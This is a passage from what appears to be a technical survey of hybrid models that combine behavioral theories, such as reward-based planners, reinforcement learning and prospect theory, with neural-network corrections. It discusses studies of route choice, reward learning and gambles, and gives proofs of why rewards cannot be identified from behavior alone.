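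This gain is much larger than in the single-choice studies, perhaps partly because the reward function was so simple. The planner had four fitted weights for all of Tokyo, while the correction had over 7,000, each tied to particular roads. If a junction has a long red light that the reward omits, the correction can make turns there less attractive. Ma and Seo did not test a planner with a separate constant for every turn, which would be a useful comparison. They also did not compare the hybrid with an imitation network, so it is unclear how much of the likelihood gap it closed. Because the correction is tied to particular roads, it cannot be applied to a street that does not exist yet, whereas the planner's four weights can.

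Ma and Seo used a made-up network with four routes, one of which closes, to show a limitation of their correction. In their invented data, the closure increases the use of one remaining route by 32% and another by 6%. The correction cannot reproduce this difference because it compares only turns at the same intersection, so it predicts a 13% increase for both. Their main model spreads the effects to neighboring roads with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a network. This model matched the invented data. In Tokyo, it improved the log-likelihood by another 0.01 nats per trip, with more than ten times as many parameters in the correction.

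### Learning the difference between two rewards

Sometimes a modeler has a policy for people in general and wants to know how one person's reward differs from theirs. It is possible to learn this difference without knowing the general reward. Suppose the policy τ comes from a softened planner with an unknown reward r and temperature T. Then

T ln τ(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The V terms cancel when summed along a route, except for those at the start and the destination, which are the same for every route. A planner with the reward T ln τ + g therefore chooses routes with the same probabilities as one with the reward r + g. The modeler can use the policy τ in place of r and fit only g.

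Residual Q-learning, a 2023 method for adapting an existing policy to an additional reward, uses this relationship. MEReQ, from 2024, infers the additional reward from the times a human expert steps in to correct a robot following the existing policy. The calculation is the same as planning with a penalty at every step, with τ as the prior and g as the reward. The weights fitted with a frozen prior can therefore also be read as estimates of how the person's reward differs from the one behind the prior.

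That reading depends on the general population planning as the model assumes. The algebra works for any τ, because a softened planner with T ln τ as its reward would follow τ. If τ reflects habits and mistakes, g is the difference between what one person wants and a mixture of other people's wants, habits and mistakes.

A reward can also start from the modeler's own guess. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained robots with

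r̂(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + g(s, a)

where r₀ is a rough reward written by hand, generated by a language model or learned from demonstrations. The network learns g from comparisons, in which a teacher sees two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. In most experiments the teacher was a program that knew the true reward. On a task of pressing a button, a reward learned from demonstrations and then retrained on comparisons reached a success rate of 20%. Keeping that reward fixed and learning a correction to it reached 100%.

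These experiments measured whether robots completed tasks and did not test predictions of human choices, but one result matters for models of people. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of r₀, so that it rewarded the wrong behavior, the robot still reached a success rate of 100% because the learned correction undid the reversal. This is a strength in a robot, but a modeler who read r₀ as a description of what the teacher wanted would have had it backwards and could not have detected the mistake from the robot's final performance.

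### Training the parts together or in turn

Wang and colleagues preferred to fit the theory first because a network trained at the same time might learn everything the theory could have explained. The theory would then no longer keep the combined model's behavior regular. Sifringer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a simulation in which the true weights on two variables were −2 and 1:

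| Training order | Estimated weights | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Theory first, then network | −1.41, 0.75 | −942 |
| Network first, then theory | −1.59, 0.82 | −758 |
| Together | −1.95, 1.0 | −721 |

The studies disagree mainly because their networks receive different inputs. In the learning logit, the network doesn't receive the theory's variables, so it can absorb little of their effect and joint training is fairly safe. Wang's network receives all the variables, including the theory's. When the theory and the network shared inputs in Sifringer's simulations, the ratio of the weights was off by 460%, which is the damage that Wang and colleagues feared.

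Fitting the theory first shrinks its weights toward zero, because whatever the theory omits looks like randomness, and a logit fits extra randomness with smaller weights. In the table, fitting the theory first gives a weight ratio of −1.88, close to the true −2, but both weights are about a quarter too small. If they are then frozen, they stay too small even after the network has explained some of the apparent randomness. A modeler could avoid much of this by freezing only the ratios between the weights and refitting one common multiplier, equivalent to λ, along with the network.

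Ma and Seo started the planner's weights at the values fitted without a correction and the correction at zero, then trained both together.

The estimated reward can also depend on the order of training. For the walker's noisy block, fitting the reward first gives −2.39, and training an imitation policy first gives −1, as before. If the modeler trains the two together with no further restriction, every value in between fits equally well. A later section gives the general proof.

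### Limiting the size of the correction

A penalty on the correction settles such ties. The modeler maximizes

average log-likelihood − ρ × average of f(s, a)²

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the same number to f for every action changes no probabilities, so f should first have its average over the available actions subtracted. Cao and colleagues derive this squared penalty from the assumption that the true reward is normally distributed around r₀.

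Raising ρ moves the hybrid toward the plain planner, whereas raising λ in the previous two sections moved it toward imitation. When ρ is large, the fitted reward accounts for any behavior it can express, including the walker's old habit of going east.

The Tokyo results show this pull. In the plain planner, the weight on speed was 0.087, meaning that drivers preferred faster roads. With an unpenalized correction, it was −0.007, or −0.023 in the graph version, and neither was clearly different from zero. As Ma and Seo strengthened a penalty on the correction's squared weights, the weight on speed became positive again, the weight on travel time moved back toward its original value, and the predictions got worse. They consider the weights more interpretable when they return to their original values. But a strong enough penalty would restore the plain planner's weights even if they were wrong,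 so the return isn't evidence that drivers prefer fast roads.

A hard limit on f can replace a penalty. In practice, Cao and colleagues kept g between −1 and 1, after scaling r₀ to have a standard deviation of 1. That range still let g undo a reversed reward, so a limit protects the original reward only if the limit is small compared with the differences that reward makes between actions.

Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo, in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Mode Choice Analysis*, object that the network's term in the learning logit has no limit and may dominate the theory. They dropped the separate theory and instead penalized a network for effects with the wrong sign. Their procedure generates pairs of imaginary trips that differ only in one attribute, such as the train fare, and adds to the loss whenever the network predicts that the more expensive train is more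 popular. On Swissmetro data, the constrained network satisfied 17 of 18 such conditions. Its test accuracy was only 2.1 points lower than the unconstrained network's, but its total log loss rose from 1,133 to 1,189, against 1,209 for a plain logit. The constraints removed about three quarters of the network's advantage over the logit, so much of what it had learned beyond the logit either had the wrong sign or was hard to learn under the constraints.

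### Whether the best δ measures how complete a theory is

Wang and colleagues propose that the best value of δ shows how complete a theory is. If the theory needs only a small correction from the network, it must already explain most of the behavior. Accuracy was highest with δ at 0.008 for the travel logit, 0.05 for hyperbolic discounting and 0.9 for prospect theory, and they conclude that prospect theory has the most room for improvement.

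Because a network can rescale its outputs, δ does not determine how much the network contributes unless something restricts their size. For example, a model with δ = 0.5 makes the same predictions as one with δ = 0.01 in which the network's outputs are 50 times larger and the theory's are about half as large.

The published results indicate that such rescaling happened. At δ = 0.00001, a network with outputs of ordinary size would leave the predictions practically unchanged, yet the log loss on the risk survey fell from 0.602 to 0.502. In a choice between two options, changing the difference between their scores changes the log probability of either option by at most the same amount. The network must therefore have changed the difference by at least 0.1 on average, which at this δ requires raw outputs that differ by 10,000 or more. The five-layer network lowered the loss more at the same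 δ, to 0.477, perhaps because extra layers make it easier to produce large outputs.

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that a small δ prevents overfitting. Their upper bound on the model's error is a sum that includes the network's complexity multiplied by δ. But that complexity grows with the size of the network's weights, so the bound does not tighten if the weights grow as δ shrinks. In practice, δ probably works by limiting how much the network can learn in a fixed number of training steps. The best δ would then depend largely on how badly the network overfits. The results are consistent with this, since δ was small for travel and delay, where the network alone had a higher log loss than guessing, and large for risk, where the network alone did well.

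The completeness ratio introduced earlier ranks the theories differently from δ. With equal guessing as the baseline and the lowest loss of any three-layer hybrid as the ceiling, the travel logit is 88% complete, prospect theory 24% and hyperbolic discounting only 4%, although hyperbolic discounting's δ of 0.05 makes it look nearly as complete as the logit. Wang and colleagues support their ranking by noting that δ rises with the difference in accuracy between theory and network, which was 5 points for the logit, 15 for hyperbolic discounting and 19 for prospect theory. But the network alone did much worse than the best hybrid on the delay survey. Measured against the most accurate three-layer hybrids, the differences are 6, 21 and 20 points, so the two theories of monetary choice are about equally far behind.

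The measure depends on the score used to choose δ. On the travel survey, choosing by accuracy gives 0.008, but log loss is lower at 0.00001. With five layers, choosing by log loss gives the plain logit, which would then count as perfectly complete.

A modeler could give δ a definite meaning by scaling the network's outputs to a fixed spread across options before multiplying them by δ. But in a small data set, where any network overfits, the best δ would still tend to be small even if the theory were poor. Calculating completeness from the held-out losses avoids both problems without using δ.

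## Replacing one part of the model at a time: reward learning and gambles

A single large correction can improve a model's predictions without showing which of its assumptions was wrong. Another approach is to keep the theory's structure but replace one component, such as the formula for how people update their expectations, with a small neural network. The network receives the same inputs as the formula, and the modeler refits the whole model. If held-out predictions improve, the old formula was too restrictive. If they don't and the model is still below its prediction ceiling, the problem is probably in another component or in the inputs to this one.

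Researchers have used this method mainly on two laboratory tasks: learning which option pays best and choosing between gambles. Neither requires people to plan several steps ahead, because a choice does not change the situation they face next. The models therefore use a rule for learning or calculating values instead of a planner. The results are better evidence about the method than about how people plan long sequences of actions.

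### Learning which of four options pays best

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 617,871 choices by 862 people. On each trial, a person picked one of four pictures and received between 1 and 100 points. Each picture's average payout drifted at random, so a good choice could become a bad one. Nearly everyone played several blocks of 150 trials, each with new payouts. The researchers trained their models on 690 of the people, used 86 to choose settings such as network size, and tested on the other 86.

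They compared 48 versions of a standard reinforcement learning model, and the best had six fitted parameters. It keeps a value Q for each option. When option a pays a reward r, the model updates that option's value:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) + b

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves toward the latest reward, and b is a constant offset. If α is 0.5 and b is zero, a reward of 60 raises an option's value from 40 to 50. The values of the other options decay toward a starting level, which represents forgetting. Because people tend to repeat their choices, a separate module gives a bonus to the option the person has just chosen, regardless of the reward. The model adds this bonus to the option's value and then applies the softmax rule across all the options.

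The most flexible model was a recurrent neural network. It carries a set of numbers from one trial to the next as a memory and learns from the data what to store there. It is an imitation policy, and its score estimates the ceiling. Three hybrids fall between this network and the hand-built model in flexibility.

| Model | Change from the row above | Score | Nats per choice (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
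| Best hand-built model | | 60.6% | −0.50 |
| Free-form updates | Networks replace both modules' formulas but keep their inputs | 60.8% | −0.50 |
| Context | The networks also receive the values and bonuses of all four options | 65.4% | −0.42 |
| Memory | Learned memories replace those values and bonuses as inputs | 68.3% | −0.38 |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | One network processes everything together | 68.3% | −0.38 |

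The score is called predictive accuracy, but it is the exponential of the average log-likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the human choices. Random guessing scores 25%. The log-likelihood gap between the hand-built model and the unrestricted network is about 0.12 nats. Free-form updates close about 3% of this gap, the context inputs close another 61%, and the memories close the rest.

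The free-form model can represent any rule that computes an option's new value from its old value and its latest reward, such as one that ignores small rewards or changes the value more after disappointments than after pleasant surprises. Its improvement of 0.2 points was not statistically significant, and it learned nearly the same straight-line rule as the hand-built model. So if training found the best rule, a different formula with the same inputs would not have helped. To check that they could tell the models apart, Eckstein and colleagues generated artificial choices from each model and fitted all the models to them. They could generally identify the model that had generated the choices, because the simpler models could not imitate the more flexible ones.

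The context model tests whether people judge each reward in isolation. Winning 50 points might affect a person differently when the other options seem to be worth 10 than when they seem to be worth 90. The context model's 4.6-point gain in prediction appears to support this, but the memory model predicts better without the other options' values. Its reward module receives only the latest reward and its own memory, not which option produced the reward. The context model's gain may therefore come less from comparing options than from using their four values as a rough record of recent rewards.

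The memory model matched the unrestricted network despite several restrictions. Its reward module receives no information about choices, its action module receives none about rewards, and the model adds their outputs. It also applies the same update rule to every option. Removing these restrictions did not improve predictions on this task.

### Why the incremental update failed

In the hand-built model, an option's value determines how likely the person is to choose it and is also the only record of its past rewards. The memory model separates these two roles. Suppose a person earns 30 points from option A, 70 from option B, and then 80 from one of them. Under the incremental update, the option chosen last ends up with a higher value if it is B than if it is A. In the memory model, its new value is the same either way, because the module calculates it from the latest reward and a memory of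 rewards in general, without using the option's old value.

The memory determines how the module converts rewards into values. After a run of large rewards, small differences in reward have a bigger effect on the next choice. The same reward also produces a higher value late in a block than early on, so the simulated person explores less as the block goes on. Some parts of the memory follow the last few rewards, while others reflect the whole block. The free-form update could not learn any of this because its only record of the past was one number per option.

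However, the researchers had removed the old value from the module's inputs. The result therefore shows that the old value isn't needed to predict choices in this task, but not that people never average an option's payouts. People also have little reason to average over long periods in this task, because payouts vary around their current mean with a standard deviation of 4 points, while the means wander with a standard deviation of about 15. A statistically optimal learner who keeps choosing the same option would put about half the weight on its latest payout, and more after some time away from it. Averaging could matter more in a task with noisier payouts.

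Eckstein and colleagues also had each fitted model play the 4,134 blocks by itself, then compared its behavior with people's. People were more likely to stay with an option when it paid 40 and then 60 than when it paid 80 and then 60, as if they expected the trend to continue. The hand-built and free-form models were more likely to stay after 80 and then 60, because the earlier 80 raises a running average. The context and memory models reproduced the human pattern.

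People also chose the same option for 6.9 trials in a row on average. The free-form model averaged 4.5, the context model 5.5 and the memory model 7.5, which was not significantly different from the human figure. People tried all four options in turn about 5.4 times per person. The memory model did this 4.6 times, closer than the other hybrids but still significantly less often than people. The memory model's estimate of a person's current sensitivity to reward also predicted response times, which were not in the training data.

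As with Centaur, part of the network's lead may come from adapting to individuals, since the hand-built model used one set of parameters for everyone. Eckstein and colleagues found that such adaptation could not explain their main results, because the memory model also captured changes within a person over time, but they do not rule out a contribution. A hand-built model with separate parameters for each person would be a useful addition between the first two rows of the table.

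### A different order of steps

*Predictive and Interpretable* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, applied the method to a similar task with 908 usable participants. It began with a simpler model that had only a learning rate and a temperature, with no forgetting or repetition bonus. A free-form update did improve predictions slightly. The learned rule resembled the standard one for options with high values, but low values stayed low however large the reward.

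One possible reason for the different results is that the network in the 2023 study was compensating for the lack of forgetting and repetition in its starting model. Once the starting model included both, the free-form update added nothing. The data sets also differ, so the comparison does not prove this. The researchers suggested another explanation for the odd rule. Participants who weren't paying attention would earn little and hardly respond to rewards, while attentive ones would earn more and respond strongly. A network fitted to both groups could produce a single curve that describes neither.

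The two studies also reached different conclusions about learning. The 2023 paper reported mechanisms "strikingly similar to classic RL" (reinforcement learning). But its value models, including those with a memory, were built to update incrementally, because they added the network's output to the option's old value. The 2026 memory model matched the unrestricted network without using the old value.

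The best structure may also vary with the task. In reversal learning, the most rewarding option changes without warning. *Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Reveal Flexible Context-Dependent Information Processing in Reversal Learning*, a 2025 preprint, reports that a context model predicted human choices better than classical models and reproduced how people behaved around the reversals.

### Theories of choice between gambles

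The approach comes from research on gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They then relaxed the assumptions of classic theories in stages.

In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble with payoffs x_i and probabilities p_i is Σ u(x_i) p_i, where u(x_i) is how much people care about each payoff. Peterson and colleagues trained a network to learn u instead of choosing a formula. Its predictions matched the majority choice on 81.41% of held-out problems. Prospect theory adds a function w for how people distort probabilities, which makes the value Σ u(x_i) w(p_i). Learning both functions raised the match to 82.33%. The learned functions resembled those theorists had proposed,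 with extra money mattering less as amounts grow, but the distortion of probabilities was weaker than usual.

The next model could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way but still had to value each gamble separately. It reduced squared error relative to prospect theory by more than prospect theory had reduced it relative to expected utility. An unrestricted network that received both gambles at once produced the largest improvement, reaching 84.81%. How people valued a gamble therefore seemed to depend on the other gamble.

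To find out how, the researchers returned to the structure of prospect theory and gave u and w extra inputs. Letting u depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly. Letting it depend on the payoffs of both gambles improved them a lot, and letting w depend on the probabilities of both improved them a little more. Giving both functions all the payoffs and probabilities brought no further improvement, probably because the model then had too many parameters for the data. So when replacing a component doesn't improve predictions, the original may have been adequate already, or the new one may have been too hard to train.

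The final model contains two versions of u and two of w, and networks set the weight of each version for a given pair of gambles. When one gamble is better in every respect, the model uses a fixed choice probability. This mixture matched the majority choice on 84.15% of problems, and its squared error was slightly lower than the unrestricted network's. One version of u weighs losses more heavily than gains and the other does not, so the mixture describes when loss aversion applies.

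### When a component absorbs careless answers

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of Peterson's online participants with those from an earlier laboratory study. A network trained on either dataset learned something specific to its participants and predicted the other dataset less well. The network trained on the laboratory data had a squared error of 0.53 on held-out laboratory problems and 2.77 on the online problems (all errors are multiplied by 100). The network trained on the online data had errors of 1.30 online and 1.94 in the laboratory.

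The difference was clearest when one gamble was plainly better. In 95% of such problems, between 84% and 100% of laboratory choices went to the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% online. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were careless. They kept the laboratory network and changed only the last step, which turns preferences into choices. In the revised model, some people guess, and the others choose less consistently than in the laboratory. When fitted to the online data, the model has 27.6% of people guessing and shrinks everyone else's log odds to 62% of their original size. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the revised model predicts 76%. The error on the online test problems fell from 2.77 to 1.53.

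Peterson's models had no separate component for guessing, so other components may have accounted for it. One of these may be the fixed probability for plainly better gambles, which could reflect inattention as easily as a strategy. Replacing components one at a time can locate a failure only in the components that the modeler included.

### BEAST-GB: a theory's predictions as an input

A modeler can also leave a theory unchanged and give its predictions to a machine-learning algorithm, along with the description of the problem. The best-known example uses BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), BEAST values an option by adding its estimated average payoff to the results of mental sampling. The sampling represents four behavioral tendencies, including a preference for the option less likely to bring regret.

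BEAST-GB feeds these predictions into gradient boosting, an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the trees before it. The inputs also include features that describe the gambles and features based on the separate mechanisms in BEAST. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* that BEAST-GB won a competition with 210 training problems and 60 test problems.

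The researchers express accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, which is how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, which was not a statistically significant difference. With so few problems, most of the accuracy came from the theory. The only entry that used no behavioral theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20. Because the measure is roughly inversely proportional to squared error, that entry's squared error was about one and a half times the winner's.

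Plonsky and colleagues also retrained the winning model without some of its inputs. The model predicted less accurately when they removed BEAST's predictions, and also when they kept those predictions but removed the features based on BEAST's mechanisms. In a separate test on 48 gambles without feedback, they gave the predictions of five models to a simpler tree-based algorithm. The table gives the equivalent number of observations.

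| Model | By itself | As an input |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with random choice | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Prospect theory without random choice | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Every model was more useful as an input than alone. The two that predicted best alone also made the two best hybrids, but decision by sampling did better than prospect theory without random choice when each was used alone, and worse when each was used as an input. BEAST came first even though its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback, which played no part in these choices. The researchers also point out that a tree-based algorithm would do just as well if BEAST's predictions were reversed, so that 0.9 became 0.1, because it needs an input that separates one kind of problem from another and can learn the direction from the data. The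 hybrid's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the theory's own predictions are right, as with the robot whose learned correction undid a reversed reward. BEAST's predictions were mostly right in the competition, since their correlation with the winner's predictions was 0.963.

Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST by itself fell behind neural networks as the amount of data grew. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report better results for the hybrid, BEAST-GB, in the final version of their paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. On two large data sets, it predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioral models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than generalizing directly from choices observed in other settings.

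The comparison by Thomas and colleagues gives an idea of how large such effects are, although it did not include BEAST-GB. They trained a tree-based model with psychological features on the online data, and its error on held-out online problems was 1.03. Two neural networks without those features had errors of 1.30 and 1.33. Training the first network on artificial choices generated by BEAST before the real ones reduced its error to 1.00, but the same pretraining did not help the second. When they trained on laboratory data and tested on online data, the tree-based model had an error of 1.76, compared with 2.53 for BEAST and 2.77 for the network.

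BEAST-GB predicts well, but its trees can correct any parts of the theory at the same time, so its accuracy does not show which mechanism failed. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky instead rewrote BEAST so that they could fit its parameters with the method used to train neural networks. This keeps the mechanisms visible, and a modeler could then replace them one at a time.

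### Replacing parts of a planner

A modeler could apply the same procedure to a planner, such as the 4-in-a-row model described earlier, which scores positions, searches among moves and adds random lapses. The modeler might begin by replacing the scoring formula with a neural network. If the network received the whole board, it could learn to give a low score to any position where the opponent is about to win. That would improve the predictions even if the real fault were a search that stopped too early, and the modeler would wrongly blame the scoring formula. Giving the network only the pattern counts that the original formula used would limit this problem, though some of those patterns also indicate threats.

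Adding new inputs and new formulas in separate steps is safer, as is repeating the replacements in a different order. If a new search rule helps only while the old scoring formula is in place, the new search rule and the new scoring formula are probably fixing the same errors. Held-out choices of the same kind as those used to fit the model may not show which component caused the errors, but choices in positions where a longer search and a different scoring rule lead to different moves could.

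## Why prediction alone cannot separate reward from correction

Replacing one component at a time can locate a fault only if the components make different predictions, and a reward and a learned correction often make the same ones. Suppose people choose between two buttons, each with its own prize, and press the left one 80% of the time. The log-odds of left, ln(0.80/0.20), are 1.386. In a hybrid model with λ = 1, that number is the sum of the difference in reward between the prizes and the correction in favor of the left button. Many pairs of numbers add up to it:

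| Explanation | Reward difference, left minus right | Correction for left | Press left now | Press left after the prizes swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer the prize on the left | 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| People like both prizes equally and favor the left button | 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 80% |
| People prefer the prize on the right but strongly favor the left button | −1 | 2.386 | 80% | 97% |

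These models have the same held-out log-likelihood, as did the three rewards fitted earlier for the walker's noisy block. Their predictions differ only when the prizes swap places, because the reward difference then changes sign while the correction still applies to the left button.

The choices do not even show which prize people prefer. The fitted reward favors the left prize only if the behavioral prior gives the left button a probability below 0.80. A modeler who reports that people prefer the left prize is therefore claiming that fewer than 80% would press left if the prizes were identical, which nobody has observed.

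Forecasts of how people will respond to a new policy depend on how a model divides their behavior between reward and correction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. The tax had changed too little for the researchers to extrapolate from past changes, so they estimated what car buyers want and computed how buyers would respond to other tax rates. A hybrid model could have fitted the same purchases while attributing part of the buyers' price response to a fixed correction, and it could then have forecast a different response to a new tax rate.

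### Any reward can reproduce any behavior

If the prior is unconstrained, observing sequences of choices does not help separate reward from prior, even though one reward then has to explain behavior in many states. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, any bounded reward r, any penalty weight λ, and any discount factor γ below 1 (the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay), there is a prior τ with which the penalized planner reproduces π exactly.

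The proof works backwards from the planner's solution. A penalized planner chooses actions with probability

π(a | s) = τ(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Solving for the prior gives τ = π exp((V − Q)/λ). The prior's probabilities have to sum to 1 in every state, which requires

V(s) = −λ ln Σ_a π(a | s) exp(−(r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)])/λ)

V appears on both sides of the equation, so we need to check that a solution exists. If two guesses at V differ by at most d in any state, the resulting Q values differ by at most γd. The right-hand side is a kind of average of the Q values, so it also differs by at most γd. Each pass through the equation therefore shrinks the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated passes converge to the same V from every starting guess, so there is exactly one solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline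 RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves this contraction property for the ordinary softened planner, and the same argument applies here.

Given V, the modeler computes Q and sets τ proportional to π exp(−Q/λ). By the equation for V, the rescaling factor is exp(V/λ), so τ = π exp((V − Q)/λ), as required. A planner given r and τ computes its values with the usual recursion, V(s) = λ ln Σ_a τ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ). The modeler's V satisfies this recursion because each term in the sum equals π(a | s) exp(V(s)/λ) and the π terms sum to 1. By the same contraction argument, the recursion has only one solution, so the planner arrives at this V. The planner's policy is then τ exp((Q − V)/λ), which equals π.

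The argument assumes only that r is bounded. If the correction is added after planning, the proof is to set f = ln π − Q/λ, which makes any such reward fit π.

For example, in the two-corner problem from earlier, east is worth 1 and north leads to an alley or a main street worth 0. Every trip ends after two moves, so γ can be 1. Suppose 40% of people go north and half of those take the alley. The table compares a model in which people like the alley with one in which they dislike it just as much.

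| Reward of the alley | Prior for north | Prior for the alley | Predicted north | Predicted alley | Predicted north if the alley closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 40% | 50% | 27% |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 40% | 50% | 74% |

Both models fit perfectly, but if the city closes the alley, one predicts that fewer people will go north because the attraction is gone, and the other predicts that many more will because the nuisance is gone.

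### What remains unknown when the prior is known

If the modeler knows τ, the reward is no longer arbitrary. Rearranging the planner's solution gives

r(s, a) = λ ln(π(a | s)/τ(a | s)) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that, when the prior is uniform, each choice of V gives exactly one reward that fits, and no other rewards fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous states and actions.

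Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also give an intuitive count of the unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one value of V for each state. An unknown prior adds another n(k − 1), so the total number of unknowns is nk, the same as the number of values in the reward.

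Any two rewards that fit the same behavior with the same prior differ by a term of the form h(s) − γ E[h(s′)], where h is any function of the state. Adding such a term is called potential-based shaping, and *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) showed that it never changes which policy is optimal. Without further assumptions about the environment, it is the only kind of addition with that property.

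Shaping that leaves a model's predictions unchanged in one environment can distort them in another. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to walk or to take a bus to the station and continue from there. Adding 1 to the reward for boarding the bus and subtracting 1 from every move out of the station changes none of her predicted choices, because the two changes cancel whenever she takes the bus. If the city reroutes the bus to an equally convenient square, the model with the original reward still predicts that she takes it half the time. With the altered reward, she still gets the bonus for boarding but no longer passes through the station, where it would be subtracted, so the prediction rises to 73%. Shaping leaves predictions unchanged in the new environment only if the modeler recalculates the shaping term for the places where actions now lead, which requires knowing which part of the fitted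 reward is shaping.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used, and it does no harm if it doesn't change the result of that use. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged and which leave the result of each intended use unchanged.

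Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for staying at home. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and traces it to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Setting r to zero for the anchor action a₀ turns the formula above into

V(s) = −λ ln(π(a₀ | s)/τ(a₀ | s)) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀]

This recursion again has a single solution, and V then determines the reward of every other action. But the anchor identifies the reward only if the prior is known. If the prior can vary freely, any bounded reward fits the behavior, including every bounded reward that assigns zero to the anchor action.

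### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When many explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether that preference could identify a person's reward from their behavior. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where the planner may be any rule that turns rewards into a policy. Any reward then trivially fits any behavior, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. The proof for hybrid models is narrower but in one way more troubling, because its planner does maximize reward and the freedom to fit any behavior comes entirely from the prior.

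Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as short as any that fit:

- a person who wants nothing and follows the observed policy anyway
- a person whose only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they do
- a person who wants the opposite of what they do and always picks the worst action

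A few extra lines of code turn a description of the policy into any of these planner-reward pairs. The true pair cannot be much shorter than they are, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

They also argue, but do not prove, that a description most people would accept as reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

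The first two pairs have counterparts among hybrid models. One has a reward of zero and an imitation policy as its prior, and the other has a uniform prior and a reward flexible enough to reproduce every choice. Preferring a smaller network or fewer parameters may rule out one of these models, but it gives no reason to think that the other separates reward from prior correctly.

People constantly infer each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observing behavior. They call them normative assumptions and expect that a few would make the problem tractable. A hybrid model already contains some. In the two-button example, the modeler assumed that the correction stays with the left button when the prizes move.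 An unrestricted planner could respond to the swap in any way, so observing more environments does not necessarily help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting.

### Choosing the smallest correction

If the squared penalty described earlier is weak enough to leave the predictions unchanged, it picks the split between reward and correction that has the smallest correction. This can bias the reward.

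Suppose a driver scores roads by x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the time a road saves and x₂ is how smooth it is. The modeler's reward includes only x₁, but the correction can depend on both. Faster roads tend to be smoother, with x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e, where e is independent noise. Both x₁ and e have mean zero, and their variances are 1 and 0.75. For any weight w that the reward gives x₁, adding a correction of (1.5 − w)x₁ + e makes the total equal the driver's score.

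| Weight on time saved | Correction | Average squared correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5x₁ + e | 3.00 |
| 1 (true) | 0.5x₁ + e | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | e | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.5x₁ + e | 1.00 |

Least squares gives a weight of 1.5, which leaves a correction of x₂ − 0.5x₁. The predictions are perfect, but the reward overstates the value of time by half because it includes the value of the smoothness that usually comes with speed. Checking whether the correction is correlated with time saved would lead a modeler to accept this weight and reject the true one, because the correlation is zero at 1.5 but 0.5 at the true weight.

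Predictions for new roads may not reveal the error either. A fast, rough road with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 has a true score of 2, but the fitted reward gives it 3. If the network has learned the exact relationship and extrapolates it, the correction subtracts 1 and gives the true score. If the correction is specific to particular roads, as in the Tokyo study, the forecast for a new road uses the uncorrected score of 3. In either case, a planner who interprets the weight as the value of an hour saved gets the wrong figure.

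### The same problem in models of physical systems

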